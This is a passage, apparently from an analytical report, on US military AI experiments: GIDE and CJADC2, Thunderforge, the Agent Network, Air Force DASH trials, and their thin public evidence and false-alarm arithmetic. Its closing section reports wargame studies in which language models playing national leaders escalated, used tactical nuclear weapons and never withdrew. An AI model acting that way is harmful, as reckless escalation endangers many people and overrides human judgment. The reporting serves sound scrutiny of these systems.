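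The evidence behind the claim is thin. Alerts on historical data show that a sign was present in the record, but whoever chooses the record usually knows what happened next. A fair test would run the software on each past day with only the data available by then, count the alerts that led nowhere, and compare the results with those of analysts given the same images. If NORTHCOM did this, it did not publish the results. Neither the briefing transcript nor the releases on GIDE 2 and GIDE 3 contains an error rate. The Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) notes that much of the experiment is classified, so some measurement may exist that is not public.

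Officials cited other kinds of success. VanHerck called it "monumental" that all the commands had worked in one environment during a live exercise. Strohmeyer reported that the commands wanted to know why they were not already using the tools. *From Data to Insight* goes further and claims that GIDE 1 proved AI could help process data in real time, although that round was a tabletop exercise on old data. NORTHCOM called the series "technology risk reduction", meaning that its purpose was to show that the parts worked together. VanHerck suggested in July 2021 that a large exercise the following spring could "validate" the tools, so he evidently did not think GIDE 3 had already done so.

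### How often an alarm would be right

An error rate matters a great deal here because preparations for a major attack are rare. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose an adversary really is preparing an attack on 1 day in 1,000. The software raises an alarm on 95% of those days, and raises a false alarm on 5% of all the others. The share of alarms that are right is

(0.001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.00095 ÷ 0.0509 ≈ 1.9%.

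A system that is 95% accurate is wrong in about 98 of every 100 alarms, because almost all days are ordinary. One monitored site would produce about 18 false alarms a year, and a hundred sites with the same error rate would produce about five a day.

An analyst could add a second source with the same error rates, such as intercepted radio traffic, and count only the days on which both raise an alarm. If the two sources' errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm on 0.25% of ordinary days (5% of 5%). The table shows the effect over 100,000 days.

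| Rule for raising an alarm | Alarms on 100 days of real preparation | Alarms on 99,900 other days | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Two independent sources agree | 90 | 250 | 27% |
| Two sources agree, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 90 | 2,498 | 3.5% |

Requiring a second independent source makes an alarm about 14 times as likely to be real, but it raises the number of real cases missed from five in a hundred to ten, and nearly three alarms in four would still be false. The last row is probably closer to practice, because a large exercise fills the parking lot and increases radio traffic at the same time, so both sources pick up a real change and mislead in the same direction. If the second source is another agency's copy of the first report, the share of alarms that are real stays at 1.9%.

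This arithmetic supports VanHerck's proposal to treat a first alert as a reason to look again. Staff would need to point a second sensor on only about 5 days in 100. Almost all of those looks would find nothing, but each would use few resources.

The chance that an alarm is right also depends on the starting odds. If intelligence already suggests a 1-in-20 chance of preparation on a given day, a single alarm with the same error rates is right half the time. Analysts therefore need to know how tense the situation was before the alarm, which they cannot learn from the software's count of vehicles.

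### Time to deter, or a reason to move

VanHerck based his case for early warning on what he called decision space, the time and the range of choices that leaders have before events force them to act. In *Deter in Competition, Deescalate in Crisis, and Defeat in Conflict*, VanHerck (2021) wrote that leaders who expect a conventional attack on the homeland and have no good defense have two bad choices. They can strike first and risk a nuclear war, or absorb the attack and then respond. If a warning arrives before the bombers take off, leaders can also telephone the adversary, state publicly what they have seen, or move forces so that the attack looks less likely to succeed.

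He gave Breaking Defense a hypothetical example based on Russia's buildup near Ukraine in the spring of 2021. If satellites, intercepts and social media had given three more days' notice, diplomats and allies could have used that time to negotiate or prepare. The example supports his argument, because diplomacy is slow and three more days would help. But detecting a buildup does not show whether an invasion will follow. Russia did not invade that spring, though it did the following February, after another buildup.

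At the July briefing, a reporter asked whether the system might create a self-fulfilling prophecy, since people would interpret the new information through existing fears about an adversary's intentions. VanHerck first replied that humans make all the decisions, which does not answer an objection about human judgment. People can also trust a machine's output too readily. In a stronger second reply, he said that the military already reacts to its competitors because it learns of their moves late, when a leader may have only escalatory options left, and that earlier information should make the situation more stable.

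Whether he is right depends largely on what leaders do with the extra time. A phone call after a false alarm is embarrassing at worst, and it may produce an explanation. Moving bombers or ships is riskier, because the adversary can see the movement but not the reason for it. In the illustration, one source gives about 53 false alarms for every real warning. Responding militarily to each would make sense only if the good done on the one real occasion outweighed the harm done on the other 53. With two independent sources, the ratio falls to about three to one, and a cautious deployment becomes much easier to defend.

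The more serious danger is that a response can damage the evidence. Suppose a false alarm leads the United States to send bombers closer. The adversary puts its own forces on alert, disperses its aircraft and calls officers in to the command post. The parking lot fills and radio traffic rises, so both sources show the signs the software was set to find. They agree because both reflect the adversary's reaction to the American move. A commander who treats them as independent would become more confident just as the evidence became less reliable. The adversary may also be using its own warning software.

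Staff could avoid this outcome by logging every American movement alongside the alerts and discounting any change that followed such a movement. They could also require a call or a second independent source before any visible deployment. VanHerck did not set out such rules in the interviews and articles where he argued for his proposals, and he tended to mention phone calls, public messages and troop movements together, as if they were similar tools.

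Different people would also make these decisions. VanHerck said that warning would produce options for the Secretary or even the President, but he also said he would move troops into a deterrent position "as an operational commander". The software would not order that movement, which would stop short of using force. But a commander could order it because of an alert, before national leaders had decided how to respond. VanHerck wanted to apply the same approach to intercontinental missiles, where a mistaken warning would be most dangerous.

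## Building options across commands: the 2023 experiments and the minimum viable capability

Once people believe an alert that a crisis may be coming, national leaders need to know their options. After the CDAO took over GIDE, its team spent much of 2023 working on how the military assembles them.

Building options across commands is hard because the forces that could matter in one region are often in another. An aircraft carrier that might deter an attack in the Pacific may be in the Middle East under CENTCOM, whose commander has good reasons for keeping it there. The Secretary of Defense decides whether to move it, and the Joint Staff sets out the alternatives. The Pentagon's remedy is global integration, in which the combatant commands and the Joint Staff share planning data so they can handle a crisis worldwide rather than region by region.

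### Slides, emails and hundreds of hours

In 2015, before the software existed, General Joseph Dunford, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called for a stronger Joint Staff to follow threats that crossed the boundaries between regional commands. In the 2023 rounds, Colonel Strohmeyer's team tried to build global plans from the commands' proposals and found that more staff officers did not necessarily make the process faster. Each command gathered its options in briefing slides, emails, conversations and video calls, and the Joint Staff then had to combine them. Strohmeyer said this took hundreds of staff hours and hundreds of emails, Breaking Defense reported.

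The hours could go into checking options for conflicts. If each of the 11 commands sends in three options, there are 55 pairs of commands and nine pairs of options within each, so staff have to check 495 combinations for two options that claim the same ship, tanker aircraft or stock of missiles. If one command then revises an option, staff have to check it again against the 30 options from the other commands. Each slide also shows forces as they were on the day it was made, so a ship that has since sailed may still appear in port.

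### The shared workflow

Officials have published only an outline of the new method. The fullest account is in Strohmeyer's remarks at the Washington think tank CSIS on March 26, 2024, transcribed in *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024).

The first step is to share records about forces. All the commands and the Joint Staff have live access to the same logistics or munitions record, usually in the cloud. If CENTCOM moves a ship, INDOPACOM and the Joint Staff see the change without needing an email.

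The second step is to combine what the commands know about adversaries. Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*, quoted Strohmeyer as saying that the commands had already learned new things about competitors from the combined data. Strohmeyer added "AI aside", so at least some of this gain came from putting the data in one place.

Next, the commands propose their options through common staff procedures, which the team wrote between the sixth and seventh rounds. The Pentagon has not published them. In the CDAO press release *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Sixth Global Information Dominance* (2023), Craig Martell, then head of the CDAO, mentioned only workflows that allow for "faster, more data-informed, human-in-the-loop decisions."

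The last step is to compare the options by their worldwide effect. Strohmeyer said that forces should move because the move creates a "global effect", not just because a commander has requested them. When INDOPACOM requests a carrier, the Joint Staff has to decide whether INDOPACOM needs it more than CENTCOM does. If the Joint Staff were planning for global effect, it might instead leave the carrier where it is and send bombers to Europe, if it thought that would worry the adversary more.

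Live data can quickly show whether two options need the same ship, but not whether moving the ship would deter anyone, which depends on how a foreign government would interpret the move. There is no public account of how much the software tries to judge deterrence. NORTHCOM's third round had included a tool, Matchmaker, that produced deterrence options, but officials have not explained whether it or a successor became part of the new workflow. Strohmeyer also did not say how many hours the new method takes, so the time saving is plausible but unmeasured.

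### Four rounds in 2023

The table gives what officials disclosed about each of the four rounds that the CDAO ran in 2023.

| Round | Dates | Purpose | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIDE 5 | January 30 to February 2 | Learn whether the department could run joint experiments that put software into use at scale | The department ran the series in place of a single command |
| GIDE 6 | June 5 to July 26 | Refine the software, using realistic scenarios | The round lasted seven weeks instead of four days, and the team found that British participants could not see some of the data |
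| GIDE 7 | Second half of the year | Refine the software further | Staffs had new procedures for working across commands |
| GIDE 8 | Two weeks late in the year | Deliver something that staffs would use daily | Data sharing with Britain worked |

GIDE 5 brought together military and civilian staff from every service and several combatant commands, some at the Pentagon and some at their own headquarters. Martell wanted to find the barriers to sharing data in policy, security, connections and screen design, and to show that AI could improve work ranging from deterrence to targeting. Dietlin's official story called it the first joint, globally integrated experiment of its "level and scale". NORTHCOM had involved all 11 commands two years earlier, so the difference was mainly that the Pentagon was in charge.

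*DOD CDAO Wraps Up 8th Global Information Dominance Experiment for CJADC2* (Bennet, 2024) reports that participants in the first three rounds reviewed policies, wargamed global crises and tried out tactics and procedures. Officials have not said which crises the participants wargamed or what options they produced. Strohmeyer announced a "metrics-based approach" for GIDE 5 and said that GIDE 6 would build on its metrics, so the team evidently took measurements, but it has not published the results.

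Unusually for the Pentagon, software engineers sat next to staff officers at the commands and the Joint Staff, watched them use the tools, and heard directly what did not work. During each round, Strohmeyer's team tried to apply lessons within 24 hours, and it carried larger ones over to the next round. In the summer of 2023, Deputy Secretary Hicks told the CDAO to deliver a basic version of CJADC2 by the end of the year. That left too little time to build much from scratch, and Strohmeyer later said the team "essentially went with what we had for the most part."

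### What Hicks announced and what she withheld

Hicks announced the result on February 21, 2024, at a CDAO symposium in Washington. "The minimum viable capability for CJADC2 is real and ready now," she said, calling it "low latency", meaning that data arrive with little delay, and "extremely reliable". The capability combined software applications, live data, working networks and new operational concepts with people at several commands. She declined, for security reasons, to say "where or what that capability is for."

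DefenseScoop's *What's next for the new CJADC2 minimum viable capability* covered a press briefing the next day, at which Martell and his colleagues would not name locations or specific applications. Strohmeyer said the first year had focused on global integration, which would let the commands and the Joint Staff "see globally and act globally" to deter. He also said both were already using the capability "in current real-world operations", but he did not say which ones, so the phrase could cover anything from tracking supplies to planning a carrier's movement.

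The capability had two parts, which Strohmeyer called mission threads. According to Bennet, GIDE 8, the round in which the team delivered the capability, focused on global integration and joint fires. Joint fires means striking a target with whichever service's weapon suits it best, and INDOPACOM was developing its Joint Fires Network for this task. At the February briefing, Strohmeyer described only global integration as delivered. The joint fires part may have been less mature, or he may have been less free to discuss it.

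Accounts of how much the minimum viable capability achieved varied. Defense One's *The Pentagon's connect-everything effort has a minimum viable product* (2024) presented it as the initial version of an effort to link the vast majority of the Pentagon's IT systems. Demarest more modestly described it as tying together some existing applications and data feeds. That fits what Martell told reporters when he called the capability "the set of use cases that we tackled first" and said there were far more.

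Funding also limited the capability. Fiscal year 2024 had begun in October, but Congress had not yet passed a budget, so the government was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that broadly holds spending at the previous year's level. Strohmeyer acknowledged that his team could not deliver the capability at the scope and scale it wanted. When Hicks declared the capability ready, she also asked for the money to spread it. She said a combatant commander had told her that the advances the command was relying on from the CDAO were "dead in the water" without the 2024 appropriations (Clark, 2024, *Hicks Announces Delivery of Initial CJADC2 Capability*). After Congress passed the spending bill about a month later, Strohmeyer said that the delay had slowed his team considerably and that it could now send the tools to more commands.

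Officials had reasons to present the work favorably. They wanted the money, and they described the milestone as a signal to China. GIDE was also partly meant to show Congress what resources and authorities the effort would need, according to GovCIO's *Pentagon Developing Data Integration Layer to Enable JADC2*. The announcement may still be accurate, but its claim of extreme reliability came without a number, and no outside body has published a test of it. The closest thing to outside confirmation is the gain GAO saw in CENTCOM's supply planning. The same audit, more than a year after Hicks's speech, still found swivel-chair analysis across much of the Pentagon. Both findings are consistent with a real capability that had reached few staffs.

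### Minimum viable, for a crisis

A minimum viable product is the smallest version of a software product that customers can use. A company releases it early because customers' complaints are a better guide than its own guesses. Martell said that the Pentagon had replaced "product" with "capability" because the release was a collection of code and staff procedures. He saw the alternative to early release as a process in which officials spend five years writing requirements before anyone uses anything.

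Releasing software early helps a team find problems it did not think of when writing requirements. Nobody had thought to require that British officers see the same map as Americans. Large military exercises take place every 12 to 18 months, while many officers change jobs every two years. Gregory Allen, the CSIS interviewer, pointed out that an officer might therefore see one exercise in a posting but eight GIDE rounds. Hicks pushed the team to be candid, and told Strohmeyer that she would count it as a failure if he could not tell her where he had failed.

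Strohmeyer also uses history to argue for speed. He worked at an air force headquarters in Hawaii whose walls still have bullet holes from the Japanese attack of 1941. He has served in Britain, where a few people before the war combined radar and radio into a system for directing fighters, which allowed the Royal Air Force to barely hold out in 1940. He argues that if the Pentagon waits for an attack before learning to use its data, it will probably be too late.

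British controllers could check a radar plot against an aircraft's real position, so their mistakes showed up within minutes. Users of the Pentagon's software notice a frozen screen or a missing data feed just as quickly, but nobody can check a deterrence option like this. If the United States sends a carrier and no attack follows, the carrier may have deterred it, or the adversary may never have intended one. Fast cycles of use and repair will therefore improve the parts of the software whose failures are visible, such as its speed and screens, but may leave the quality of the options much the same.

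Crises are also too rare to provide a large sample. If the participants had wargamed 20 global crises in 2023 and experts had found no serious error in any resulting set of options, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, because a system that fails 14% of the time has roughly a 5% chance of getting through 20 trials without a failure. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 trials without a serious error. Four rounds a year could not include that many full wargames, though a separate test on stored scenarios might.

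Strohmeyer has compared GIDE with SpaceX, where the control room cheered a rocket's explosion for the data it produced. That attitude makes sense when the rocket is empty, but GIDE's tools were in use in real operations while the experiments continued, so some of the people finding the faults were also relying on the software. He said front-line users tolerate this risk because they feel the need for better tools every day. That is a fair argument about a tool whose faults mainly hurt its users, but a badly chosen military deployment could harm many people who never agreed to try the software.

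Radha Plumb, then a senior Pentagon acquisition official, named three tests for a minimum viable capability: whether it worked, whether warfighters endorsed it, and whether the department could sustain it over time. AFCEA's *CJADC2 Works But Consistent Funding Needed* reports that recent testing had been positive on the first two. Both tests are reasonable, but users may endorse software because it saves them time, regardless of its effect on their decisions. Neither requires the department to compare the options staffs produce with and without the new method.

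Plumb doubted the third more, since the capability combined the work of 20 vendors and did not fit the Pentagon's usual budget categories. By July 2024 she headed the CDAO, and she gave another interview that month, published in CSIS's *AI Transformation at the DOD* (2024). She said the office was still working out what evidence the Pentagon's independent testers would need from its wider environment for developing AI. She thought the best way to find out was to take one use all the way through the system. That is sensible for an office with many uses to serve, but it means the first users come before the independent evaluation.

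### From GIDE 9 to GIDE 14

The ninth round, in February and March 2024, included the most informative test officials have described. Staff from several commands had to quickly produce the kind of recommendation a logistics chief makes, such as the best vehicle for moving supplies. Some had a generative AI tool that showed its sources, so they could check whether it had invented something, and the others worked without it. Strohmeyer called the test "single blind" but did not explain the term. Participants must have known whether they had the tool, so presumably the judges did not know who had used it.

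The rest of the series lacks a comparison of this kind. But when Allen asked about the results, Strohmeyer said the tools had a lot of value for certain uses, such as searching open sources for changes in a road network or writing a first draft of a commander's briefing. He gave no scores, times or error counts. If the assisted group was faster and made fewer mistakes, publishing the margin would have helped his case.

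GIDE 9 also shows how basic the first release had been. The CDAO had promised a data layer for GIDE 6 that would work with any vendor's software. In March 2024 Strohmeyer said that GIDE 9 had demonstrated a completely vendor-neutral layer "for the first time ever", which puts that achievement after the February announcement.

By May 2024 the CDAO had held six rounds since the relaunch. The team had decided that one every 90 days was too slow, so it added weekly "mini-GIDEs", in which a small group of users tries out one workflow. Breaking Defense's *CJADC2* (2024) reports that participating organizations had to give others open access to their data. At the time, Strohmeyer rejected one common picture "to rule them all" and wanted each unit to choose or build its own applications on shared data. Maven has since spread to every command, which has moved the Pentagon some way toward a single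 platform.

In July 2024 the office held its first forum for companies. *Pentagon to expand industry pool for CJADC2 experimentation* (Albon, 2024) described it as an effort to settle how firms could add command tools to later rounds. Daniel Holtzman, the CDAO's chief information officer, promised a demonstration by the end of 2025. MeriTalk reported that he planned to build up to the voyage of a British carrier group, which would cross the areas of three US commands on the way out and three on the way back, connecting to new partners along the way. The voyage would be a good test of global integration because the responsible command would change along the route and the ships' data would have to follow them.

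GIDE 13, in April 2025, brought several companies' generative AI tools into existing operations. A defense official told DefenseScoop that such tools also supported combatant commands between experiments, but did not answer questions about who made them or what they were for. The official also said GIDE 14 would take place during Pacific Sentry, an INDOPACOM exercise.

There appear to be no public results from GIDE 14 or from GIDE's part in the British voyage, and no public mention of a later round. In July 2026 the CDAO's web page, *CJADC2*, still described the experiments as quarterly, with all 11 commands and allies taking part, but named no round. At the earlier pace, the series would have reached about GIDE 17 by then. The CDAO may have continued the experiments without publicity, or the series may have lapsed, as it did in 2022, while the page stayed the same.

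### Money and management

The public budget figures do not show what GIDE itself costs. The Pentagon's 2024 budget request included $1.4 billion for CJADC2 work across the department, and the following year's included about the same amount. For fiscal year 2025, Allen put the CDAO's own research request at around $650 million. Of this, $348 million was for shared infrastructure and tools for developing AI. Plumb called this portion "seed money" that the services and commands might later add to.

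Responsibility for CJADC2 has been just as spread out. Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, set up a steering group to pull the services' projects together. Luckenbaugh, in *It's Time to Move Out on CJADC2 Capabilities, Adm. Grady Insists*, quoted Grady as saying that after earlier rounds the department would "write a report", whereas it now meant to leave working tools behind. Someone has to maintain those tools, and Strohmeyer expected the CDAO to act somewhat like a program office, at least in the near term. Plumb replaced Martell, who had declared that CJADC2 "belongs to us", as head of the CDAO in 2024, and by March 2026 Cameron Stanley held the post.

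Deputy Secretary Feinberg asked for his acceleration plan that month, two years after the announcement. The Pentagon was still deciding who should run the whole effort, so Plumb's worry about her third test had been justified.

### What reaches the Secretary and the President

Commanders use software that pairs a missile with a ship when they are preparing to strike. The tools for global integration matter earlier, while national leaders are still deciding whether to send forces, wait or negotiate. Strohmeyer's examples of strategic decisions were whether to move a carrier group or munitions, and how to deter an adversary. Moves like these usually need approval from the Secretary, and sometimes from the President.

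Much of the Joint Staff's influence comes from choosing which options decision-makers see. A President can reject every option and ask for another, but in a fast crisis may lack the time and detailed knowledge to think of one. Whoever writes the list therefore settles part of the decision, and software that supplies the data, compares the options or removes those that look infeasible helps shape it too. Hicks said that data and AI are "not weapons" but general-purpose technologies, like electricity. That comparison fits the networks better than it fits software that helps choose which options a President sees.

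The shared data could bias the list of options toward military moves. The records officials describe cover forces, munitions and supplies, which makes it easy to build and compare options that move forces. An offer to the adversary's foreign minister or a decision to wait has no fuel requirement or arrival time. A good staff would add such options by hand, but the military moves would come with their figures already worked out. A wrong figure in the shared data would also be harder to catch because it would affect every option alike, whereas two commands' slides might have disagreed and revealed the error.

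Staff have always shaped what leaders see, and merging slides by hand also distorted the list of options. An option could drop out because it arrived late, or because a tired officer merged it with one that looked similar. With live data, the Joint Staff could offer more options and show what other commands would lose under each, such as CENTCOM's protection if its carrier left. This is the best argument for global integration, and it is probably right for routine force movements.

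No official has said publicly that an option built this way reached the Secretary or the President, so the software's influence on national decisions is unknown. That influence would also depend heavily on whether the staff used the hours saved to question the assumptions behind the options or to send the options up sooner, which leaders in a crisis are more likely to ask for.

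## Drafting and comparing military plans with AI

When leaders consider moving forces, a staff has to write a plan setting out which units go where, in what order, with what supplies and for what purpose. Software already does part of this work in some headquarters, and the Pentagon has hired companies to automate much more of it.

### How a staff makes a plan

Under US joint doctrine, a planning staff first studies the mission to work out what higher commanders want, what limits they have set and which forces are available. It estimates what the enemy can do and will probably do. It then writes several courses of action and wargames them, playing through the enemy's likely reply to each. The staff compares them on criteria such as speed, losses and risk. The commander picks one, asks for changes or sends the staff back to develop others. Once the commander has approved a course of action,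 the staff writes the full plan and the orders.

Doctrine also sets five tests for each candidate. It must be adequate (it would accomplish the mission), feasible (the forces and supplies exist and can arrive in time), acceptable (the result is worth the losses and risk), distinguishable (it differs in substance from the others) and complete (it covers who does what, when, where and how). Feasibility is mostly arithmetic, so software can check it well. Acceptability is harder to check because it depends on what a commander and a government are willing to lose, and databases don't record that.

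Much of the work of planning is finding the necessary information. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025), planners need the locations of possible targets, the readiness of units, transport schedules, the capacity of bridges and seaports, and stocks of everything from ammunition to spare parts. Even a peacetime redeployment requires most of this information.

### Checking whether a plan can be supplied

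The simplest use of software is to check whether a draft plan is feasible. CENTCOM planners described to GAO a link between two data systems that does this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner wants to send a force to a forward base for 12 days. The force burns 40,000 gallons of fuel a day, the base holds 300,000, and trucks bring in 10,000 a day. The stock falls by 30,000 gallons a day and runs out after ten days. With the systems linked, the planner sees the shortfall at once and can either shorten the operation to ten days or find another 5,000 gallons a day.

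Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, and Brigadier General John Cogbill had described similar tools after a 2023 exercise, in Defense One's *‘Everything you see is live’ as CENTCOM shifts to digital tools* (2023). With a few clicks, a logistician could see the fuel, rations and medical supplies at any base in the theater. Planners worked in a shared space that drew on the same picture of supplies and forces. The command had more than 150 live data feeds, but the briefers also counted data as live if it had been updated within the last 24 hours. In the fuel example, a day-old figure could be wrong by 30,000 gallons, a full day's fuel under the plan.

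Neither account includes a measured time saving, and both come from officials who built or used the tools. The claim is still plausible, because the software adds up numbers that a planner can check by calling the base. But the claim covers only one of the five tests, and a plan with enough fuel may still fail the others.

INDOPACOM wants to go further and is trying to use AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of tasks by themselves, to work through linked planning questions at scale. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust* (2026), Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, gave the example of a ship that has to launch a missile. Planners must know whether the ship has enough fuel to get there, whether it will need more on the way back, where it can reload, and what state the launcher and the weapon are in. Each answer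 affects the others. The change matters because the fuel calculation uses a fixed formula, whereas an agent built on a language model may also select which calculations to run, and it can leave one out.

### Thunderforge and the Agent Network

With generative AI, which produces text on request, the software can write plans as well as check them. CDAO officials wrote after the thirteenth GIDE round that such tools had significantly sped up the handling of information about maneuver, intelligence, fires and logistics, but DefenseScoop reported no measurements to support the claim.

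Thunderforge is the most ambitious planning project with a public record. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead it, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners and INDOPACOM and European Command as the first users. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reports that the military wanted software that could summarize large amounts of information, draft operations plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically, and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. These tasks cover nearly every planning step except the commander's choice of a course of action. The office expected the first versions to support campaign development and the allocation of resources across a theater, which are decisions about how to fight a war as a whole.

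Stephenson said in May 2025 that INDOPACOM was using language models to assess courses of action and would bring Thunderforge into the second half of its annual Pacific Sentry exercise against a simulated enemy. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025), he called a large language model "just a stepping stone to agentic warfare." beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which excerpts IEEE Spectrum, reports that several agents examine a war plan in parallel, each for a different military domain, and flag weaknesses that the human planners missed. INDOPACOM tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, when the project was still at an early stage.

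Using a language model to criticize a plan is fairly safe. If the criticism is wrong, the staff loses some time, and if the model misses a flaw, the staff is no worse off than before, provided it has not cut back its own review. Drafting is riskier because the draft becomes the starting point for all later work. Scale AI said its tools would be "always under human oversight", which could mean that an officer rewrites a draft or only skims and approves it. Neither command appears to have published results on how often Thunderforge's drafts or criticisms were right.

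Changing the model behind any planning tool can change the options it gives for the same request, so staff who have learned one model's weaknesses would have to learn the new one's. In early 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, INDOPACOM had built AI into its headquarters and relied heavily on the company's Claude. Stephenson said the command had been planning since the previous September to depend less on any one model and was "just going faster". The ban may not have affected Thunderforge, whose announced language models came from Microsoft and Scale AI.

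In June 2026 the Department of War launched the Agent Network, which brings this kind of software closer to targeting. The CDAO leads it with European Command, Southern Command and INDOPACOM. The network builds on Palantir's command software and on the work of Lumbra, a smaller company whose software coordinates AI agents. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The CDAO's website describes the scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

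Officials say the Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. If so, the software cannot start an attack, but it still has to pick the few changes that become options from thousands in the data each day. A commander who sees only the options cannot review that filtering. The department promised rigorous testing but has published no results. *Agent Network*, an article by the Potomac Officers Club, a company that runs events for defense contractors, reports that the deputy secretary and a senior research official review the project's results every month, so some measurements should exist inside the Pentagon.

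### What the Air Force measured

The most detailed public numbers on machine-generated courses of action come from an Air Force series called DASH, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The team for the Advanced Battle Management System, the Air Force's contribution to CJADC2, runs it in Las Vegas with unclassified data. In the second and third rounds, six companies and one Air Force team built tools for a single step of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. Crews then solved problems with and without the tools. A larger event in May 2026, called MASH (the M is for "Multi"), linked three such steps.

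| Round | Task | People alone | Software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Recommend possible actions against a target | Baseline | About seven times as fast | No more mistakes than people, according to the Air Force |
| DASH 2, 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | On par with people, but one tool's recommendations were only 70% valid |
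| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a course of action around the match | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | Best tool 97% usable, people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time | No figure published |

Reports on the quality of the plans differ somewhat. TWZ's headline on the first round was *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. For the second, Deb Henley, who writes for the Air Force wing that hosts the series, called the software's accuracy "on par with human performance" in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all the machine's plans would work. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he described the kind of error as failing to choose the right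 sensor for the weather. Henley and Claude can both be right if the people also made mistakes. But a plan with the wrong sensor looks much like a good one, so finding the fault takes an expert.

Finding such faults takes time, which reduces the gain in speed. Two companies in the second round each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute checking each solution would need five hours for a single problem. If only 70% were valid, as with the weaker tool, about 90 of the 300 would be invalid. Henley reported that one adjustment to that tool's algorithm would have raised its validity above 90%, but that is a prediction, not a test result.

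Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that, in the third round, 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those people produced. People took around 19 minutes. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, said the machines were "up to 90% faster" and took under a minute. A 90% reduction from 19 minutes would leave about two minutes, so the two figures probably describe different tools or problems.

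The comparison is also between the best of seven tools and typical human performance. Ohlund listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress, with about 20 pages of briefing papers to absorb. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could process them. None of the tools was ready for operational use. The organizers saw no hallucinations, but they had given the software limited data that people had already checked, and operators added the weather by hand.

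These caveats weaken the claim that software plans better than people, but leave a narrower and more useful finding that software with well-prepared data can quickly combine many unfamiliar facts without leaving any out. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

Reviewers would still need to check plans from the best tool, even though 97% of them are usable. If the errors are independent, a list of ten would contain at least one unusable plan about 26% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Under the same assumption, three human options, each with a 48% chance of being usable, would include at least one usable plan about 86% of the time. Speed therefore matters less for getting one workable plan than the headline figures suggest, although a commander with only the human options would have more trouble telling which one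 works.

Errors also build up across a chain of steps. The Air Force's model of battle management has 13 steps, one of which is writing courses of action. If software did each of the 13 with 97% accuracy, with no corrections in between, only about 67% of the results would be free of error. MASH tested part of such a chain. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quoted Captain Adam Sochia as saying that his team finished five or six tasks in the time that one had taken a week earlier. That gain is far smaller than the 400-fold one that Breaking Defense calculated for the second round, probably because people still had to read, check and submit the work. Some of the team's gain may also be due to its extra week of practice.

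In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes another round in which the organizers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario and set problems with no perfect answer. These conditions are closer to real command, but Henley gave no figures for speed or accuracy. The Air Force wants to move the tools it validates to classified networks.

All these experiments concern tactical battle management, not theater plans. Typical problems were planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Experts can judge within minutes whether a missile would reach its target or a tanker would arrive in time. A theater plan covers months of operations and, like a deterrence option, depends on how an enemy government would react. The 97% figure does not measure how well software would draft a plan for a campaign against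 China.

### Language models in simulated crises

At the level of governments, the available evidence comes from games. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run simulated countries that could negotiate, arm or attack. All five escalated in some runs, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have not always been more cautious. In a 2026 paper, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in almost every game but rarely launched all-out nuclear attacks. None ever chose to give way or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when a game had a deadline.

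In these games, the model played the national leader and its choice took effect at once. In a headquarters, intelligence officers could question the facts, lawyers could object, and commanders could ask for another option. The researchers also supplied the list of possible moves, and a model may treat a fictional war as a story that needs a dramatic ending. The rate of nuclear use in the games is therefore not an estimate of how often a staff with an AI tool would recommend nuclear use, let alone how often a President would agree.

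The effect of deadlines is more likely to carry over, because it depends on how people describe the situation to the model. Staffs in a crisis nearly always work to a deadline. If mentioning the deadline makes a model's drafts more aggressive, officers might attribute the change to the crisis itself. A headquarters could easily test for this by giving the tool the same problem with and without a deadline and comparing the options.

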